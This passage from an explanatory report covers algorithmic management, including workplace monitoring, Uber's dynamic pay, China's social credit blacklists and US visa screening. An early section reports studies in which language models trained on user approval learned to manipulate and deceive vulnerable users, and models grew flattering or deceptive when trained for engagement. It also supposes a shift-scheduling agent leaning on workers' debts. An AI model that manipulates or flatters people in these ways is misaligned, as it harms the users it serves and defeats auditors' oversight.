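Deciding which changes are bad is harder. The woman in the example may be glad of her new interest by day 30, although she would have objected on day one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) compared eight ways to define what a system should aim for when it can affect people's preferences. Each either allowed some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. Teachers also change what pupils care about, so banning all such influence would rule out much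 that people value.

Chatbots can learn to manipulate the people who rate them. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to deceive and manipulate them. One model told a simulated user, a recovering addict, to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week.

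Even when only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have more than a one in three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Further safety training and filtering out harmful replies with another model helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. Because the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate each reply, the experiment can't show how many real people would reward manipulation.

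In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model days after releasing it because the model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed by weakening the signal that had limited flattery.

People seem to reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a flattering model about a personal conflict made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. An operator that trained the model on those ratings would make it even more flattering.

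Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

None of these experiments involved an agent managing staff. But an agent rewarded for filling Sunday shifts could, by the same process, learn which workers give in when it mentions their debts. The company's records would show only that more people had agreed to work.

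### Better behaviour or better-looking data

People will often raise a score in the easiest way they can, so the outcome depends partly on how hard the score is to fake. A remote worker paid $20 an hour can spend $15, less than an hour's pay, on a device that moves the mouse all day. A driver who wants an insurance discount for gentle braking has no such shortcut, because actually braking gently is the easiest way to earn it.

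The operator can try to make faking harder, for example by training its software to recognise the device's regular movements. Manufacturers can then make the movements irregular. Scores may eventually stabilise, but this would not show that anyone was working harder, because everyone might have bought the improved device.

A measure that doesn't affect anyone's pay can show whether a higher score reflects better work. Suppose a call centre starts paying staff for each call they close. Before, they closed 100 calls a day, and 10% of callers rang back with the same problem. Now they close 130, but 35% ring back. The number of closed calls has risen by 30%, while the number of problems solved has fallen from 90 to about 85. The company would do better to leave repeat calls out of the pay formula and use them to check whether the formula works, because paying for fewer repeat calls would give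 staff a reason to discourage people from ringing back.

Accident counts can also be used to check whether monitoring improves safety. Scientific American reports that an Australian mining company reduced fatigue-related accidents to almost zero with headbands that track brainwaves. This is more convincing than higher alertness scores would be, because a miner can't avoid a crash by fooling the headband. Crash records also showed that truck drivers' hours were a poor measure of their safety.

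Faking is also less tempting when the subject shares the operator's goal. Someone who uses an app because she wants to walk more gains nothing by strapping the tracker to her dog, but she would gain money by doing so if her employer started paying a bonus for steps.

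## Automated management at work

Employers have automated more of the management loop than any other kind of operator. Software in ordinary workplaces assigns shifts, times tasks, scores performance and sometimes changes pay. Most employers use several narrow programs alongside human managers, and few have given one agent nearly all of a manager's job, as Andon Market did.

### How many employers use it

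In 2024, managers at 6,047 firms in six countries told researchers which of 15 kinds of management software their firms used. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of US firms used at least one kind to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%.

The gap between the US and Europe is much wider for software used to evaluate people, according to figures in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026).

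| Use of software | US firms | Firms in the four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation of workers | 90% | 35% |
| Rewarding good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Tracking the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Monitoring the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |

Only 1% of Japanese firms used software to sanction poor performance.

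Many of these tools are not AI. The survey's definition is broad enough to include a program that only collects data about workers, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to how many firms let software make decisions. The fieldwork also took place between June and August 2024, before most of today's AI agents existed.

The survey respondents were mid-level managers at workplaces with at least 20 staff, and they may not know everything their firm's software does. More than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses. Some of that could come from a tendency to agree with survey questions, but the tendency would have to be very strong to produce a gap as wide as 67% to 4%.

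Stan reports that the OECD attributes the gap to differences in regulation. Workers' resistance may matter too. Among firms without such software, the OECD found that cost was the main obstacle everywhere. The second was staff resistance in Europe and Japan, and a lack of skills in the US.

### One call in a British call centre

For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026), Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers in British telecoms and finance call centres in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. They found that 81.3% of call handlers were under constant voice recording, which typically included sentiment analysis, software that rates how positive or negative a conversation is.

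Suppose a customer rings to complain about a bill. One program records the call and another rates it. The rating goes into the worker's average, which counts towards her performance score, and that score affects her variable pay. The union representatives said sentiment scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. For a worker with a £200 monthly bonus, that would be up to £80. The 40% figure comes from the representatives, not from payroll records.

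Some workers' scores dropped after the software arrived, and they could not find out why. Managers and software suppliers usually told them that only the technical content of a call counted. Many representatives suspected that the software also judged tone and marked down neurodiverse staff or people with certain accents. They had no test results to prove it, but speech recognition does make more errors with many accents.

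Employers have a reasonable argument for scoring every call, because supervisors used to judge people on a small sample. Suppose a worker takes 800 calls a month, and the calls' true scores out of 100 have a standard deviation of 15 points. A supervisor who heard five at random would typically misjudge her average by nearly 7 points (15/√5) by chance. Scoring all 800 removes that error. But if the software takes 3 points off every call because of her accent, scoring more calls doesn't correct the deduction, and the large number of calls makes the lower average look reliable.

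In some call centres, workers can ask a manager to review a call that the software scored badly. Pannini and Benassi found less hostility to the software where managers could correct its mistakes. Many managers had a poor understanding of how the algorithms worked, but a manager who listens to the call can still tell whether the worker handled it well.

### How ride-hailing apps set pay

Uber originally paid British drivers the fare, which depended on distance and time, minus a fixed share of 20%, later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The calculation uses the route, the time, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

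Uber drivers can't see the passenger's fare in the app, and Uber bars them from asking. Binns, Stein and colleagues got round this in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) by using data protection law, which lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. They analysed more than 1.5 million trips that 258 drivers made between 2016 and 2024.

| Average hourly pay after inflation, before drivers' costs | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
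|---|---|---|
| Counting all time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Counting only time driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Uber drivers' pay fell by 14% per logged-in hour but only 3% per hour of paid work, so most of the loss came from extra unpaid waiting. The figures imply that drivers spent about 53% of their logged-in time on paid work, down from 60%. Several drivers blamed the longer waits on Uber recruiting too many people, which it could also have done under the old formula. Extra waiting drivers cost Uber nothing, and they shorten the wait for passengers.

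Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of dynamic pricing. The drivers they studied had signed up through Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. Still, of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after Uber introduced dynamic pricing.

Uber said it did not recognise the figures, according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. The company said drivers see their potential earnings before they accept a trip, and that its average share over a week had been stable for several years.

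Uber can keep more of the total fares even if its average percentage cut per trip stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a driver makes one £10 trip and one £40 trip. With a fixed 25% cut, Uber keeps £12.50 of the £50. If it takes 5% of the £10 fare and 45% of the £40 fare, the average of the two percentages is still 25%, but Uber keeps £18.50.

The study similarly found that Uber's mean share of fares stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%, and it took a larger share of higher fares. The amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour on a trip. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, so the pandemic may have distorted the comparison.

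Drivers also complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. The researchers tested this by training a statistical model on one year's trips and using it to predict the next year's pay. A model trained on 2021 explained 84% of the variation in 2022 pay. One trained on 2022 did worse in 2023 than guessing the average, but one trained on 2023 explained 89% of the variation in 2024. The change made drivers' old experience much less useful, but the new system had patterns they could learn in time, though this would be harder for them than for a model with more than 60 facts about each trip.

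The dispute in the United States is partly about insurance. Sellers (2026), in *Your next performance management system might work like Uber*, describes a study by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, who analysed 50,000 trips by three drivers in Florida and Texas. The drivers kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar that passengers paid in Uber's early years. By 2026, drivers in many US cities got less than half. Responding to a separate Consumer Reports study, Uber put its average US share at about 20% after insurance costs. Both figures could describe the same trip. If a passenger pays $60 and the driver gets $30, Uber's share is 50%, or 20% if Uber attributes $18 to insurance.

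Sherman compared 100 nearly identical trips by one driver on the same road. The insurance and operating costs that Uber reported ranged from $13.75 to $50. They were higher when the passenger paid more and when the driver earned less, and the day, hour and type of service did not explain the differences. An ordinary insurance premium would be unlikely to vary this way, although one driver's trips can't show how Uber calculates costs nationally.

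Sellers concludes that pay-setting software finds the lowest pay a worker will accept. The results don't establish that, because drivers' share can fall without the software estimating the lowest pay each driver would accept. Uber says its pricing inputs are not personalised.

According to *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026), Lyft, Uber's main American rival, announced in February 2024 that drivers would get at least 70% of what passengers paid each week, after external fees. Lyft also said it would show drivers how it divided each fare. In the £50 example, such a guarantee would raise the driver's pay from £31.50 to £35 if there were no external fees. Any fees would lower the guaranteed amount.

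In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange International sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports its claim that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. The £3.14 hourly fall that Binns and colleagues measured would cost someone logged in for 32 hours a week about that much, but their study can't show how much of the fall the algorithm caused. The organisation also accuses Uber of breaking privacy laws, according to *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026).

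### Job offers, ratings and suspensions

Platforms also decide which worker gets each offer. Drivers can decline offers, but some who worked with Binns and colleagues suspected that declining led to fewer offers later, and one described accepting unsuitable trips for that reason. Drivers whose pay held up after the change accepted slightly more of their offers, but this may be because they received better ones.

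Algorithms on gig platforms can use customers' ratings to determine workers' access to jobs and pay. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites research in which African-American workers received lower ratings, which then fed into these algorithms. A platform can therefore pass on its customers' prejudice even if its software never uses race.

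The heaviest sanction is suspension, which immediately cuts off a worker's income from the app. Common grounds include low ratings, suspected fraud and failed identity checks. In these checks, the worker takes a selfie and software compares it with a stored photograph. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in Britain, lost access to the app in 2021 after the company told him that his selfies did not match. He brought a discrimination claim and received a settlement in 2024. Uber denied that the automated check was the reason he lost access and said that people review such cases.

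Human review may be superficial. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in several of Uber's decisions to remove drivers for alleged fraud. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* lists "robo-firing" among the practices the organisation has successfully challenged. These cases show that wrongful suspensions happen, but not how common they are.

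Platforms differ in how harshly they manage people. An ethnography cited by Binns and colleagues found that couriers for Wolt, a food delivery app, considered its methods less harsh than Uber's.

### From headsets to bossware

Burger King's headset assistant, Patty, observes and scores staff, but managers decide on any reward or penalty. It also answers questions about recipes and warns managers when a drink machine runs low. According to Human Resources Director's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot*, about 500 restaurants were testing it. Managers can ask for their restaurant's friendliness score, which Patty measures by detecting polite phrases. The company is also working on ways to capture tone.

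Burger King told the Associated Press that Patty was "not about scoring individuals" (Fortune, 2026). CX Today's *Burger King Uses AI to Score “Friendliness” at the Drive-Thru* adds that the company combines the results by team. That protects individuals only if the team is large enough. If one person serves the drive-through during a quiet hour, a manager with that hour's score and the rota can tell whose score it is.

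Amazon collects much more detail about its warehouse workers. WFTV's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that many are tracked continuously through handheld scanners, badge swipes and workstation software. *When ‘Bossware’ Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025) warns that such systems can flag small breaches that a human manager would probably miss, then add them up to justify discipline. Bossware is a critical name for software that monitors or manages workers.

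In October 2026 a coalition of research and labour groups published *Bossware Comes to California*, which draws on the experiences of 25 workers in industries including healthcare, warehousing and software. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, writes that the report found employers using cameras, microphones, wearable devices and software, sometimes without workers' knowledge, and that some systems kept collecting data after working hours. Víctor Sánchez, whose organisation contributed to the report, said that some workers had lost their jobs and could not find out whom to appeal to. Twenty-five accounts collected by groups that campaign on the issue can reveal serious problems, but not how many Californian workers face them.

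Even highly skilled workers can find such software worrying. KQED interviewed Pa Vue, a nurse who assesses patients by phone, for *California’s New AI ‘Bossware’ Laws Are About to Take Effect* (2026). She objected to her employer running untested AI in the background while she listened for signs of a heart attack or stroke.

Workers' data can also reach companies other than their employer. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports that researchers recorded 121 instances in which nine monitoring platforms sent workers' data to outside companies, including Meta. A worker who accepts monitoring by her manager has not necessarily accepted having her data shared with these companies.

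### What managers and workers think of it

In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who use these tools said they had improved their decisions, citing better information, greater speed and more autonomy. Managers also often reported higher satisfaction with their own jobs (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*). The managers were judging their own decisions, and nobody checked whether those decisions had improved.

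Nearly two-thirds of these managers also had at least one concern. The most common were unclear accountability when a decision was wrong (28%), difficulty following the software's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%). American managers commonly thought the software reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to think it had no effect on bias or increased it.

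*Computer in command* (2024), from the centre-left European think tank FEPS, describes a survey of more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% were subject to some form of algorithmic management. Workers managed this way more heavily tended to report less autonomy, heavier workloads, more stress and less trust in management. The effects were milder, and sometimes absent, where workers had influence and managers were open about their decisions. Employers who give workers a say may also treat them better in other ways, so the survey can't prove that giving workers more say would reduce the harm.

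Managers reported more autonomy and workers reported less, so the software may partly be transferring control from workers to their managers. However, the two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions.

AI agents could also take over some of a manager's personal contact with staff. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2026), Hu, Cao and colleagues asked 13 managers and 10 workers to imagine AI clones that copy a manager's voice, style and decisions. Participants thought a clone could attend meetings, pass on information and do routine work. They also worried about who would answer for its mistakes, whether messages would feel genuine, and whether people would lose informal contact with each other. Some managers feared that a clone would make them replaceable. Reactions to invented scenarios are weak evidence about how staff would treat a real clone.

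Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who already used AI or other decision software in their jobs. Doctors could overrule the software's suggestions as a normal part of their work. Bank staff had to explain the software's loan refusals, often without knowing the reasons for them. Where software directed the work, people could depart from its instructions but had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

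One worker at a multinational chain missed talking to managers and colleagues, because the scheduling system had removed many of the reasons to do so. He and others sometimes ignored its assignments until someone came to check. A supply-chain analyst complained that a worker who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work. The study's 16 interviews are too few to show how common either experience is.

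The same worker also wanted to know why the system always put one particular colleague at the bar. He guessed that it favoured faster workers but had no way to find out. An appeal against a single shift would not answer his question, because any unfairness would lie in the pattern over many weeks. Call-centre workers have the same difficulty. If software takes 3 points off each of a worker's 800 calls, a manager who corrects one call will barely change the worker's average.

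## Government scoring and blacklists

A worker whose employer's software scores her unfairly can look for another job, but changing jobs does not protect her from a government that can stop her travelling or cancel her right to stay in the country. China's social credit system, the most famous government scheme of this kind, is a loose collection of court and agency blacklists, penalties that agencies enforce for one another, ratings of companies, and local point schemes. Much of what people outside China believe about it is wrong. For example, it does not give each citizen a single national score.

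The belief in a national score probably comes from mixing up several things. In 2014 the government published a plan for building the system by 2020, but the plan did not include such a score. Around the same time a few cities began awarding points to residents, and in 2015 an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba launched Sesame Credit, an optional commercial score. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found in 2021 that nearly three-quarters of the system's policy documents targeted companies and only about a tenth targeted individuals.

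### The court blacklist

The best-known blacklist of individuals names people who disobey court judgments, usually by not paying a debt. Suppose a builder loses a lawsuit and owes a supplier 200,000 yuan (about $28,000). He moves his savings into a cousin's account and tells the court he has nothing. When the supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment, a judge discovers the transfer and puts the builder on the list. The court publishes his name and shares it with other agencies. When he tries to book a flight, the booking system matches his identity number to the list and blocks the sale.

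People on the list also can't take high-speed trains or serve as company executives, according to China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018). Court rules also bar them from spending on luxury hotels or expensive private schools for their children, so the penalty can affect children who owe nothing.

The builder can get off the list by paying, or by agreeing a settlement with the supplier and keeping to it. The court then has three working days to delete his name. If he never pays, a listing for hiding assets normally lasts two years, and a judge can extend it by up to three more years in serious cases. The list is only for people who could pay or who obstruct the court, but a court can still restrict the spending of a debtor who has no money.

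The Financial Times put the number of people on the list at 8.54 million in December 2023, about 1% of working-age adults. China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025) reported that the list shrank the following year for the first time in a decade. The table gives the Supreme People's Court's figures for 2024, as reposted by Webull, and for the first half of 2025, from GMT8 Press' *The number of new individuals included in the dishonesty list* (2025).

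| Period | New entries | Removals through "credit repair" |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,457,000 | 2,821,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 1,033,000 | about 1,116,000 |

Together these figures suggest that about 8.1 million people were on the list in mid-2025. This estimate is rough because the court's counts may include companies.

### Shared penalties and new rules

Other agencies keep their own blacklists for offences such as tax evasion, unpaid wages and unsafe food. Under agreements between agencies, a company on one list can also lose access to government contracts or loans. This makes each penalty heavier without new inspections, but it also spreads the effects of a mistaken listing. In the 2010s some local governments added minor matters such as jaywalking. In December 2020 the central government told them to stop imposing penalties with no legal basis.

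In April 2026 the national planning agency and other departments issued a catalogue of 13 categories of information that public bodies may record and a list of 14 penalties for "dishonesty", according to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026). The list is meant to stop agencies from inventing their own penalties.

The government has also made it easier to clear a record. China Justice Observer (2023) quotes the planning agency as promising that no penalty would be permanent. Under a plan from June 2025, one website, Credit China, accepts all applications for credit repair, according to gov.cn's *China rolls out plan to improve credit repair system* (2025). More detailed rules took effect on 1 April 2026, according to *Corporate Reputation in China* by the law firm CMS. The central bank, which keeps separate records of loan repayments, offered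 a one-time amnesty. Caixin's *The Economic Logic Behind China’s Credit Amnesty* (2025) reports that people could clear overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan from their records by repaying them before April 2026.

The system is also expanding. A March 2025 guideline calls for social credit to include "all types of entities", according to Beijing Review. China Briefing's *China’s Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* adds that agencies are to share more data while better protecting personal information. In July 2026, the financial regulator announced a blacklist, starting in October, that will list severe violators for three years (Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026)).

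Companies in China, unlike citizens, get official ratings. In 2019 the planning agency sorted 33 million businesses into four grades, from excellent to poor, and the tax authorities grade companies separately. In March 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to bring such ratings together, the *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026). One aim, according to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026), is to help small firms borrow, because a bank that knows little about a firm could consult its rating.

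The government published a draft national social credit law in November 2022, but CMS found no further news of it, and NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. Until it passes, the limits on blacklists rest largely on documents that the government can rewrite without the legislature.

### Rongcheng's points

Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, came closest to the popular picture of social credit. The journalist Simina Mistreanu described its scheme in *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* (2018). The city started each of its 740,000 adult residents with 1,000 points, then added and deducted points for recorded behaviour.

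| Event | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Traffic ticket | −5 |
| Award from a city department | +5 |
| Award from the city, for example for a heroic act | +30 |
| Drunk driving | Straight to grade C |

Residents could also earn points by volunteering or giving to charity. A score of 960 to 1,029 earned an A, and 1,050 or more earned the top grade, AAA. A resident starting from 1,000 points would reach AAA with one city award and four departmental ones. The same resident would need nine traffic tickets to fall below an A, so most people who did nothing unusual would have kept that grade.

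Residents rated AAA could rent public bicycles without a deposit, got about $50 off their winter heating and could borrow on better terms. People with the lowest grades faced closer supervision and could lose access to some public benefits. Some of the rules were worryingly vague, and one neighbourhood added its own penalties for "illegally spreading religion" and for defaming others online.

Rongcheng enrolled everyone at first. In 2019 the planning agency said that cities could use personal scores to give rewards but not to punish people, and Rongcheng later made its scheme voluntary. Voluntary schemes elsewhere have struggled to attract people. In Xiamen, about 210,000 residents, roughly 5% of the population, had activated their scores by 2019.

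### Public support under censorship

Genia Kostka, a political scientist, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018 and found that 80% approved of social credit systems and only 1% disapproved. Richer, better-educated and urban people approved most, perhaps because they benefited most from the rewards. Only 7% said they belonged to a local government scheme, although about 43% lived in areas that had one, so many of the respondents had little experience of the systems they were judging.

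Censorship also limits what people know. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao told some of 750 Chinese students that the state could use social credit for repression. These students supported the system significantly less than those who were not told this. Telling students that the system helped keep order did not raise support, possibly because state media had already told them so.

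Fear is harder to measure than ignorance, because frightened people may hide their fear. A list experiment gets round this by estimating how many people hold a sensitive view without asking anyone to reveal their own. Researchers show half the participants three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

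Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues used this method in a 2024 study. Direct surveys find that over 90% of Chinese people support the party or government, but the list experiments put support for the party between 50 and 70%. If fear inflated approval of social credit by as much, Kostka's 80% would fall to between 40 and 60%. This is only a guess, because a question about debtors and bicycle deposits is less dangerous to answer than one about the party.

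### Effects on behaviour

The court's figures are the main evidence that blacklists work. According to China Daily, 2.46 million people on the list had complied with the orders against them by May 2018, up from 580,000 at the end of 2016. They made up about 23% of the 10.59 million names that courts had added since 2013. Some of them would have paid without the blacklist, because courts can also freeze bank accounts, and others on the list may not have had enough money to pay. The courts had also blocked 11.22 million attempts to fly, which proves that they enforced the ban but doesn't show whether it persuaded anyone to pay.

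The recent fall in new blacklist entries is also poor evidence that people have become more honest. New entries fell by about 2.5% in the first half of 2025, but new enforcement cases rose by 13.6%, to 5.3 million (GMT8 Press). Many courts now give debtors a grace period before listing them, which could reduce entries even if debtors were no quicker to pay.

The evidence for point schemes is weaker still. Kostka and Lukas Antoine found that many people in the 2018 survey said they had changed their behaviour because of social credit, but this evidence is self-reported and comes mostly from users of commercial schemes. Economists comparing companies in pilot cities with companies elsewhere have often reported better conduct in the pilot cities. However, the government favoured cities that were already well run, so the comparison may overstate the scheme's effect.

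### Police surveillance and censorship

China's police surveillance is largely separate from social credit and much more secretive. Blacklisted debtors have usually lost a court case and can look up their own entries, whereas people under police surveillance may never learn why officers stopped them. The most extreme example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, a region where the authorities have detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the police app connected to the platform. The app collected data from checkpoints, phones and home visits, and directed officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding their neighbours. People who were investigated could be detained without trial.

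Online censorship is a third system. Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, so the companies use software and staff to delete forbidden material and suspend accounts. A censored user doesn't automatically lose points or the right to fly.

The three systems use AI to very different degrees. Social credit needs little, because checking an identity number against a list is a simple database search. In January 2026 China Daily reported that courts were working with more than ten agencies to find debtors' assets, and that a unified online platform had been launched in 2025 to upgrade the courts' existing investigation system. This work mostly involves connecting databases. The police have used AI for years to recognise faces in camera footage. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in December 2025 that China was also developing language models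 for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor what their speakers say online.

Language models may have their largest effect on censorship. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked collection of 133,000 examples, evidently intended for a language model that would find sensitive posts. Older filters search for banned words, so users can evade the filters with puns and coded phrases. A language model can recognise a complaint about a corrupt official that contains no banned words.

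### Facial recognition and protest

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, provides the best statistical evidence on Chinese AI surveillance. They matched nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest from a database of worldwide news reports. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and more of the high-resolution cameras it needs, in the three months after unrest in their area.

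It was harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest. Governments buy cameras where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make cameras appear to cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which governments don't control, because people are more likely to gather in the street on a fine day. In an invented example, a city with few cameras has four protests in rainy months and ten in fine ones, while a city with many cameras has four and six. Fine weather adds six protests in the first city but only two in the second. In the real data, good weather also increased unrest less in places that had already bought more facial-recognition AI.

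The researchers acknowledge that they could not estimate the technology's effect on unrest directly. Unlike the weather, AI purchases were not random, so places that bought more may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. News reports are a poor count of protests in a censored country. If officials who bought cameras also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the data would show a fall in unrest that never happened. The contracts show what governments bought, but not whether police used it well.

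The finding on purchases is therefore stronger than the finding on protest. If both are right, surveillance may help a government stay in power, which carries long-term risks if its rule becomes entrenched. Beraja and colleagues also found that after winning these contracts, companies produced more new software, including products for commercial customers, so repression and innovation may support each other.

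### Screening visa holders in the United States

Democracies also monitor and penalise people, as the Dutch welfare cases showed. Since 2025 the United States has expanded its screening of foreigners' social media and cancelled some visas over what people wrote. The State Department launched "Catch and Revoke" on 6 March 2025 to cancel the visas of students it considered Hamas supporters, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*.

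A May 2025 pilot screened visa applicants connected with Harvard. The screening expanded in June to all student and exchange visitors, who had to make their profiles public, and in December to skilled workers applying for H-1B visas. The government gives this timeline in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (Clayton and Jude, 2026), filed in a lawsuit brought by three trade unions.

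In their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the unions UAW, CWA and AFT say that AI does much of the government's monitoring, and they list its contracts for several monitoring tools. The makers advertise that one tool can follow changes in a person's "sentiment and emotion" and that another analyses eight billion posts a day. On 14 October 2025 the State Department revoked six people's visas over comments about the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, and published examples of the posts.

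It is unclear how often an AI flag has led to a penalty. The department's deputy secretary had publicly invited people to report comments about Kirk, so software may not have found those posts. At a trial in July 2025, an immigration official testified that his team had examined thousands of names, mostly from Canary Mission, a website that lists critics of Israel. Clayton and Jude write that no surveillance technology identified the three permanent residents in the unions' complaint. They also say that there is no single surveillance programme, and that separate agencies use different tools for different purposes.

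The scale is also in dispute. The immigration service, which handles green card and other applications, completed 12,502 social media checks in the 2025 financial year. The Associated Press reported that the government was reviewing all 55 million people with US visas, including their social media, but the government says the part about social media is wrong. If software did read all 55 million people's posts and wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, that would be 55,000 people.

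The government's main reason is security. President Trump's orders of January 2025 direct agencies to protect Americans from foreigners who plan terrorist attacks or "espouse hateful ideology", and to act against antisemitic harassment and violence. Officials also describe a visa as a privilege. In court, a government lawyer argued that noncitizens have narrower free speech rights than citizens, with an exception for national security and foreign policy, according to GBH's *Judge hears closing arguments in foreign academics free speech case* (2025). But the State Department's instructions allow officers to revoke a visa only if they have specific information, not just suspicion, that the person is ineligible under the law.

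Critics reply that the government is punishing lawful opinions. According to UAW, CWA and AFT, guidance for green card decisions treats a map with Israel's name replaced by "Palestine" as a strongly negative factor. Software may also miss irony or context, and it can't settle whether the law protects a post. The rules are also hard to follow. Unlike a Chinese debtor, who knows which judgment put him on the blacklist and what he must pay to get off it, a student in Boston can't be sure which old post might lead to her losing her visa. Femia (2026) describes this as a choice between speaking freely and protecting one's immigration status in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*.

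The unions' surveys suggest a strong chilling effect. Of 320 noncitizen members who responded, 264 (about 83%) said they had changed their social media activity because of the surveillance. But the members who answered were probably more worried than those who didn't, and the unions ran the surveys to support their case. A drop in posting could also mislead the government, because people with dangerous intentions have the most reason to delete their accounts.

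American courts have mostly ruled against penalties for speech, but as of early December 2026 they had not decided whether the automated screening is lawful. In 2025 a judge dismissed an early challenge to the screening of student visa applicants, according to Inside Higher Ed. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the unions' case, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents them. The case can now continue, but the unions could still lose.

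Other cases concern the deportations themselves. In September 2025, after the July trial, Judge William Young found that officials had unconstitutionally targeted pro-Palestinian students and academics to silence others. He set the policy aside in January 2026. According to the Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, the government has appealed and both sides are waiting for a hearing date. An appeals court has suspended an extra protection that Young gave to members of two academic associations. In August 2026 a second judge, Noël Wise, held that deporting foreign students for their speech was unconstitutional, as Spitalniak reported in *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional* (2026).

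The immigration appeals board, part of the Justice Department, took the opposite view on 4 December and ordered the deportation of Mohsen Mahdawi, a Columbia University student and permanent resident who had joined protests against Israel's war in Gaza. The board accepted that he had free speech rights but held that deporting him for lawful speech did not violate them, according to the ACLU's *Mohsen Mahdawi Appeals Deportation Order Based on Lawful Speech* (2026). Mahdawi appealed four days later to the federal court that will also hear the government's appeal against Young's ruling, and Mahdawi can stay in the country while his case is pending.

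## What consent would require

A student who makes her social media profiles public to get an American visa changes the setting herself, so in a narrow sense she agrees to the screening. But she can't study in the United States if she refuses, and she can't know what the software will look for next year. Employers and platforms rely on similar agreements, such as the contract an employee signs on the first day of a job or the box a user ticks to open an account.

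Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, as when a patient agrees to surgery. Medical ethics usually treats consent as valid only if the patient has enough information, understands it, has a real alternative, and can change her mind.

### Agreeing to something that will change

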